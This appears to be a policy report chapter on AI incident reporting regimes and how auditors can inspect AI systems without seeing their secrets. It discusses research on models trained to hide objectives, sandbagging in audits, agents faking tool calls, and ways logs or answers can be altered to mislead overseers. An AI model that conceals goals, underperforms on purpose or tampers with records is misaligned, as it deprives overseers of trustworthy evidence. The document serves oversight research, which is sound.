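In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and advanced driver assistance. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until 2025, when the agency extended the deadline to five days. A company that fails to report can face daily fines.

The agency receives the full report, but companies may ask it to withhold three items from the public: the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended. Tesla asked for this for years, so the public file contained a note about confidential business information in place of each description. Two of these items resemble the fields that matter most for AI incidents. Without the model version, the public could not have matched the two invented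 overdose reports, but a regulator could have, because it still receives the information withheld from the public.

A company that detects more of its own failures can look worse than its competitors. In NHTSA's first figures, Tesla had reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas many other makers depend on customers or the police to tell them. For this reason, the agency warned readers not to compare companies. Likewise, an AI developer that searches 481 million transcripts will report more incidents than one that searches none.

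Compulsory reports can also be incomplete. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, which its staff had seen on video. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over the false report. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, which hurt the business far more than these payments did.

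NHTSA could establish that the company had omitted the dragging because there was a victim, many witnesses and a video. Many AI incidents leave evidence only on the developer's computers. A company that left a similarly serious fact out of an AI incident report would be much less likely to be caught, unless the law also required it to preserve the logs and let investigators read them.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

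The US government's automated channel for cyber threat indicators already combines a common schema with protection from lawsuits, but nobody outside government has to take part.

In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants in CISA's indicator-sharing channel fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. One large contributor, a federal agency, had stopped sending indicators because of security concerns about moving data out of its own system. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. The inspector general had also found in 2022 that many indicators arrived with too little context for recipients to act on.

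The 93% fall exaggerates the loss of interest because so much of the traffic had come from one source, but it is still a serious warning. Organisations that only download indicators benefit as much as those that contribute, so the channel depended on a few generous members. A voluntary AI interface would have the same problem, and its records would be far more embarrassing to share than the address of an attacker's server.

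### What a candid report costs

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same facts to prove what the company knew and when. For example, Anthropic's admission that its instructions did not rule out form submissions is a useful lesson for other developers, but a lawyer could also use it to argue that Anthropic should have ruled them out.

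The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive practices, so an internal incident log could become evidence that a company's advertising was misleading. The agency has already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it launched in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

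California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack and has since subpoenaed details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Other California officials had judged that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, so a company can evidently face a state investigation over an event it had no duty to report.

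Not every subpoena results from a company reporting its own failures, though. A coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and asked mainly about consumer matters. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes a list that includes advertising, health data, children and older people, and models that flatter their users. The FTC had also begun its investigation before Anthropic's October report.

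Anthropic contacted the government itself, and within a day the White House's Super Intelligence Force accused it of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", in the statement that Curi and colleagues published. The task force also warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, which gives a company good reason to report quickly once it has decided to report. But a company whose incident nobody else has noticed may conclude that not reporting is safer.

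Anthropic's lawyers evidently see openness as a risk. According to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, the company warned in its filing for a stock market listing that its public statements on AI safety and regulation could bring heightened government scrutiny. Such filings include even unlikely dangers, so this is weak evidence of how likely the scrutiny is. The warning does show that the company has considered the risk, and so far it has published anyway.

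Admitting mistakes may also be less expensive than lawyers expect. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits or stays, although hospitals had feared that full disclosure would bring more of them. Claims were also settled faster. The study cannot show how much of this was due to disclosure, because it had no comparison group, malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan, and patients got money as well as an explanation.

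### Safe harbours and negligence

GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours, which would make it less risky for companies to report their own failures. One objection is that a careless company could escape the consequences of its failures by reporting them, leaving the people it harmed with no redress.

Southwest Airlines nearly avoided a fine by disclosing a violation it had not yet corrected. The FAA has a programme for airlines, separate from NASA's, that normally spares them a fine if they disclose a violation and correct it at once. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline accepted the disclosure and let the planes carry passengers for about another week. Six of the planes had cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors went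 to Congress, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

The programme's rules were sound, since they required the airline to stop the violation immediately, but they failed because the official who applied them wanted to keep the airline happy. An AI safe harbour could fail in the same way, particularly if the agency that granted it also hoped to promote the industry or depended on companies' goodwill for information.

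Denmark offers the best evidence that protection can work. Its air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported a mistake, and the press could obtain their reports. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and confidential, with penalties for staying silent or leaking a report. Controllers who reported within 72 hours were safe from punishment unless there had been an accident, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Peter Majgard Nørbjerg of Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

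Many of the extra reports must have been about minor events that nobody would previously have written down, so the 65-fold increase does not show that understanding of Danish air safety improved by the same factor. The figures also cannot separate the effects of the duty and the protections, because the law introduced them together. But the increase is too large to dismiss, and a duty alone seems unlikely to have produced it, since controllers could have kept quiet.

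The EU later adopted a similar approach for all aviation. Its regulation withholds protection from people who show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". A rule like this answers part of the negligence objection. An AI company could keep its protection if it had not foreseen that a model would fill in a police form, but not if it had seen this happen in May and changed nothing by July.

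Under a 2005 US law, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot use that analysis against the hospital. The patient's lawyer can still obtain her medical record. In the overdose case, a similar rule would protect the software firm's internal review of why the unit went missing, but not the prompt, the 154-milligram recommendation or the log of which model version produced it. The patient could still prove her case, but her lawyer would have to find the cause without the firm's review.

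### Duty, confidentiality and immunity together

These records support a legal duty to report a short list of serious events and near misses, confidential treatment of the detailed account, and limited immunity from penalties for companies that report quickly. Automated Indicator Sharing gave companies legal protection but did not require them to contribute, and contributions collapsed. The crash order required reports without protecting the companies that filed them, and Cruise left out the most damaging fact. Denmark combined all three measures and got the largest increase in reports. No system here did well with only a duty or only a promise of immunity, though the comparison is rough because aviation staff had professional reasons for reporting that AI companies may lack.

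Immunity for companies that report their own failures should be narrow. It should cover regulators' fines for the reported event if the company also preserves its logs and fixes the fault, and it should leave victims free to sue. It should not cover concealment, repeated failures of the same kind or faults the company already knew about. In the United States, only Congress could guarantee this immunity. If federal officials advised agencies to be lenient with companies for a year, companies' lawyers would know that California's attorney general was not bound by that advice.

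Anonymity is much harder to give AI companies than pilots. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people might have written it. Only a few companies run agents at the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so anyone in the field could often identify the developer from the description. Overseers would have to keep the full account to themselves, and might share only the type of failure and the fix with other companies.

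NASA's system also protects individuals rather than airlines, while most AI proposals protect companies. Their interests can conflict, as when an engineer wants to report a disabled monitor and her employer would prefer to keep it quiet. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who disclose catastrophic dangers, but a wrong dose or a false police tip from an AI system would be far too minor to qualify. A separate confidential channel where staff could report lesser failures would give overseers a second source of information about each company.

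Companies will report their own failures in exchange for immunity only if they believe someone might otherwise find out. Radar can expose pilots' mistakes, and other people could obtain the video that Cruise had. AI overseers have few comparable ways to detect failures, but they could ask agencies and other likely recipients to report suspicious messages from AI systems. They could also send investigators to search a sample of a company's transcripts. METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to discover the January intrusion, even though METR had not asked about it. This suggests that regular outside requests would uncover more incidents than a faster reporting channel would.

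## Whether overseers can learn enough without seeing the secrets

An outside request for records can uncover an incident, but a company will resist if answering means handing over its prompts, its customers' conversations or its model. Whether an overseer needs any of these depends on what she is trying to find out. Researchers have begun to measure what access audits of models require, and engineers have built several ways to answer an overseer's question without showing her the underlying material.

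### Access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments so far. They varied an auditor's access to a model's internal workings, query limit, and computing power.

In each experiment, a small neural network called a probe stood in for the auditor. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the right answer, then tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer, and at the next level it also received the probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers measured the auditor's computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

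| | Fairness | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer return the model's real answer, or its answer to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
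| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Effect of more access | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | One hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more queries | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 with a fairly large probe | Helped up to about 100 queries, if the probe saw more than the final answer | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
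| Effect of a larger probe | Error fell by 0.02–0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

For altered answers and lies, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A classifier sorts cases into groups, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. If a lender's classifier approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15, and an auditor who estimates 0.12 has an error of 0.03. The model's answers contain the information needed to calculate this gap, so more queries help the auditor more than access to the model's internals. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave accurate estimates. For this kind of audit, a company that won't share its model's internals could offer more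 queries instead.

That exchange fails if the company may be altering the answers. In the second experiment, a dishonest developer found a very similar input on which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence, and returned that decision. A lender could do this by answering a question about one applicant with its decision on a nearly identical applicant, and the yes or no would look the same either way. Probes given only the final answer did no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Even probes given every hidden layer were far from reliable on average.

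In the third experiment, the probe had to spot replies in which a language model followed an instruction to misjudge a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. More data therefore almost made up for the missing access, but this varied between models. From the text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's, so a rule that fixed one level of access for every model would give some auditors too little.

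These scores would probably be lower in a real audit, because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to train for. When the probes were tested on kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie two models' scores were close to 0.5. More transcripts often made the drop worse, perhaps because the probe was learning details peculiar to its training set.

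Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs, though they say their method could later cover deployment logs, internal documentation and the length of an audit. Two of their three experiments also used tiny models and made-up data. A regulator therefore cannot use the results to determine how much of a hospital's log an investigator needs. The results are better evidence that an overseer who trusts a company's answers can manage with much less access than one who doesn't.

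### When outputs are not enough

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat the ability to query a model and read its outputs as the minimum access for an informative audit. This access works on any kind of model and exposes less of the company's proprietary information than deeper access does.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that such queries are useful but think they miss too much. A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors miss rare failures. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot test the parts of a system separately. In the hospital case, an investigator who could only type questions into the dosing assistant could show that it mishandled weights without units, but not whether the fault lay in the software firm's instructions or in the model. Asking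 the model to explain itself would not settle this, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached an answer.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. The first is to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it, which can bring out dangerous abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. The second is to the material around the model, such as code, documentation and internal test results. The second kind is probably more useful for most incidents. An investigator could find the cause of the overdose in a change log within minutes, but might never find it by studying the model's billions of parameters.

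The best-known experiment on this question is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, failed. This suggests that API access may not be enough, but one team's failure is weak evidence. Because the successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, it is also unclear which mattered more.

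*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game with similar limits, a search for models that deliberately underperform in tests. It involved ten models and one team of auditors, and the researchers who ran it say it provides no quantitative guarantees. They tried several promising techniques only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the search could be repeated many times. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model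 to continue, and raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. These results count against the assumption that deeper access always produces better audits. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to use the evidence from its tools well. The sandbagging game paper still considered humans better at detection. The most successful tool also needed the model to continue raw text, which chat products do not normally allow, so an auditor with an ordinary customer account could not have used it.

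Together, the experiments support giving auditors freer and more varied ways to query a model before giving them its weights. Internal access matters most when the company or the model may be deceiving the auditor.

### Limits on time and place

Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by limiting what each auditor may use, for how long and where. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

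| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| 3 | All internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A release that depends on the result |

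The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promises evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards that the code mentions, from current best practice to more innovative methods. A company and an auditor could then use the same definitions when they disagree about how much access is appropriate.

Auditors also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest period in their classification, more than 20 working days, would let evaluators design tests for a particular model and repeat any that went wrong.

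An auditor's account can expire on a set date and give access only to the files the task requires. Gomez and colleagues also list limits on how fast auditors can retrieve data. Such limits need not harm an audit much, since the largest audits in Goyal and colleagues' experiments used 3,000 transcripts per model, while copying a leading model from its answers would usually require far more.

Auditors can examine the most sensitive material in a room at the company, on its computers, with no way to copy files out. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Embedded evaluators at AI companies already work in a similar way.

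A less expensive option is an API that runs an auditor's analysis on the model's internals without revealing the parameters. This is hard to secure because some results would let an auditor reconstruct part of the model, and even word probabilities can reveal its size and design. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that someone should rule on requests the developer objects to.

People can leak secrets as well. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly hire one another's researchers. That seems right, and companies manage this risk with contracts and access controls, which they could also use with evaluators.

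Tight limits on access can leave overseers' mistakes uncorrected. METR's investigators cleared up one misreading only on their third visit to OpenAI, and they would have published it if their access had ended after the first.

### Sending the question to the data

An overseer can avoid handling sensitive records by sending a program to the company and receiving only the result, as the Food and Drug Administration does through Sentinel. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a test of this method at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data in the same format, which they used to write and check their program. Dailymotion then reviewed the program and ran it on the real data. Without seeing that data, the researchers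 found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

The same method could help with the overdose. Suppose the investigator sends the software firm a program that counts the requests on 3 November that gave a weight without a unit. The program also checks whether the firm's instructions to the model mentioned pounds on that day and a week earlier. It returns one number and two yes-or-no answers. If the line about pounds was there in October and gone in November, the investigator has a strong lead without having read the instructions, which the firm spent a year writing.

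However, she has to know what to ask. The program would miss a fault she had not thought of, such as a change in how the firm rounded doses. METR's investigators learned from transcripts that OpenAI's agents feared the scorer, and nobody would have written a query in advance to check for that. Queries therefore work better for routine monitoring and testing specific suspicions than for a first look at a new kind of failure.

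The company also decides which programs can run. It has to review each one, because a carelessly or dishonestly written program could return the secret text itself, a few words at a time. But according to Beers and Toner, in every deployment up to early 2025 the company could also reject any question it disliked. They suggest that legislation should require companies to answer important questions. The Digital Services Act's rules for vetted researchers, which leave the final decision to the regulator, offer a model.

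### Hardware enclaves

An auditor may want to keep her test questions secret, since a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. The developer also wants to keep its model secret. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, lets them run the test without the auditor seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip also computes a hash of the software inside, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the software. It signs this hash with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. Each side sends in its secrets only after checking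 the signature and confirming that the hash matches that of the program it has approved.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this in 2024 by running an evaluation in a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and agreeing.

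The pilot tested the procedure but not how well it protects secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of one of its own models, and the institute's secret test was five rows of a public biology dataset. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the institute could see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide. The test used a single enclave, and the participants warned that in a larger cluster the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. They also found the security checks hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

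In 2026 Google DeepMind provided a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for two separate tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used confidential questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. No model had processed those questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

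This is an advance, but the evaluators still had to trust Google on several points. Normally each side can black out parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's engineers could not rewrite all of the model's code to allow this check, so some of it went in without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. Protection against a cloud company depends on the company having little reason to cheat, and that assumption is weaker when the company also owns the model being tested.

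Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model from 2025 that fits on one chip. The largest models need many chips, and these tests have not yet shown that the method works securely at that scale. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations intended to inform voluntary standards.

With more development, an enclave could help to explain the overdose. The developer would load the old and new versions of the model, the software firm would load its instructions, and the investigator would load the doctor's request with and without the unit. The enclave would release only the model's four responses. If the old version prompted for the missing unit and the new one defaulted to kilograms, the investigator would have an explanation without anyone revealing their secrets to the others.

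### Summaries of conversations

Overseers who want to know how people use a model could read summaries instead of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for its own use. One model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a short summary, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

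Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private data reached the final summaries. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

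An overseer investigating the dosing assistant would get nothing from the system as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, because their published results exclude business customers. Even if Anthropic included those customers, two patients' overdoses would probably fall below the minimum group size or be absorbed into a large group about medicines. The minimum size protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the rare events that the overseer most wants to see.

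Clio's privacy protection also has weaknesses. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a few facts about a user and could add conversations to the data could learn that user's medical history from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. The final privacy check missed major leaks. The share of vulnerable conversations fell as the total number grew. The study did not attack Anthropic's live system, where an attacker might have to insert a very large number of conversations.

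The attack matters more when outsiders can see the results. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. Anthropic reported that independent testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the testers did not consider someone who could both plant conversations and read the summaries. A shared interface would have many readers, so its designers would have to consider such an attacker.

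Clio relies on models following instructions to leave out private details, which they usually do, but this isn't guaranteed. *Urania* (2025) describes a way to produce similar summaries with differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee that holds however the language model behaves.

### Adding noise to a count

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out the basic method of differential privacy in 2006. A differentially private system gives almost the same results whether or not any one person's data are included. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

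For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width depends on a scale, b:

b = (the most that one person can change the count) ÷ ε

standard deviation = √2 × b

Suppose a regulator publishes the number of patients who received a wrong dose each month, with noise added. Each patient can change the count by at most 1, and the regulator sets ε to 0.5. The noise scale b is then 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8. Including a particular patient changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so a reader can learn very little about whether that patient was counted.

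| True count | Published figure in about 95% of cases | Standard deviation as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,994 to 3,006 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 294 to 306 | 1% |
| 30 | 24 to 36 | 9% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 94% |

If wrong doses rise from 3,000 to 3,300 in a month, the published figures will clearly show the increase. Deaths are harder to track because the noise is large relative to the count. If no patients have died, there is about a one in nine chance that the published figure will be 3 or more. If three have died, there is the same chance that it will be zero or less. The earlier example, in which unit errors rose from 2 to 12 after a new version of the model, falls in between. The noise in the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 4, so an increase of 10 would usually show but be easy to misjudge.

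The regulator could reduce the noise by choosing a larger ε. With an ε of 5, the standard deviation is 0.28, so three deaths are easy to tell from none. But the privacy guarantee would then offer little protection, because one patient's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148.

Repeated questions weaken the protection too. Someone who asked for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.28. A system therefore has to add up ε across all the questions it answers and stop answering when the total reaches a limit. That limit would seriously constrain a permanent interface, since overseers would want new figures every month for years.

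Differential privacy designed to protect individuals does not hide a company's totals. In the earlier example of two developers that served nearly all hospitals, A could subtract its own requests from the published total and learn that B's had risen by 12 million. Even if one patient could account for 1,000 requests, the added noise would have a standard deviation of only about 2,800, so A's estimate would hardly change. To hide all 32 million of B's requests, the regulator would have to treat B as the "person" in the formula, which would raise the standard deviation to about 90 million, more than the total for both companies.

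Noise is therefore best suited to figures that a regulator publishes about common events. It is a poor way to report deaths to the regulator, which should receive exact incident reports under confidentiality rules. Companies' totals need other protection, such as combining several companies' figures or delaying publication.

### Checking that the records are complete

All of these methods can give a correct answer about incomplete data. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the company loaded every record. A company could delete the worst conversations beforehand, or supply a safer model than the one its customers use. Beers and Toner listed protection against both as future work. Goyal and colleagues' experiment on altered answers is a warning, because an overseer who receives only a final figure has little to check it against.

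Hashes offer a partial remedy. Suppose the software firm computes a hash of each day's log at midnight and sends it to the overseer. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log, but if the firm later changes a single dose, the log will no longer match the hash. The timing strengthens this check. The assistant recommended the overdose on 3 November and the bleeding began on 5 November, so the firm had no reason to hide that record when it sent the first night's hash. If the firm also hashed each record separately, it could delete one patient's data, as privacy law may require, and the overseer could still check the rest.

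A hash cannot reveal a record that the firm never logged, so the overseer needs a second source to find missing records. If the cloud provider charged the firm for 4,000 requests on 3 November and the firm's log contains 3,960, the other 40 need an explanation. The reason may be innocent, such as failed requests or a different time zone. Hospital reports provide another test, because each overdose a hospital reports should also appear in the firm's log.

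An overseer can send test requests from ordinary customer accounts, as researchers did on Instagram and TikTok, to measure how often a log is incomplete. If a firm loses one record in 20 at random, 60 test requests give a 95% chance of catching at least one gap. If it loses one in 1,000, the overseer needs about 3,000 requests for the same chance. But test requests harm nobody, so they would never expose a firm that removed only the records of patients who were hurt.

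The overseer could check for a swapped model by putting the same questions to the audited copy and the product on sale and comparing the answers. This would be only a rough check, since a model's answers vary and the product may add its own instructions and filters. A better check would be for the computers that serve customers to sign a hash of the model they are running, as an enclave does. Developers would have to build that into their ordinary services, which is much more work than a single test.

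AI agents can also tamper with the records themselves, as some of OpenAI's did by faking tool calls. A hash would not reveal that an entry was false from the start. Companies would have to record what agents do from outside the systems the agents can reach, and send the hashes before an agent could tamper with anything. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems agents use today may not keep enough information to trace what happened.

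Even with these checks, an overseer would still need to look at some original records. She could choose a small random sample each year and read it at the company's offices, together with any record that a hospital's report or a billing total shows to be missing. This would expose far less than a permanent feed of conversations, and companies could not know in advance which records she would open.
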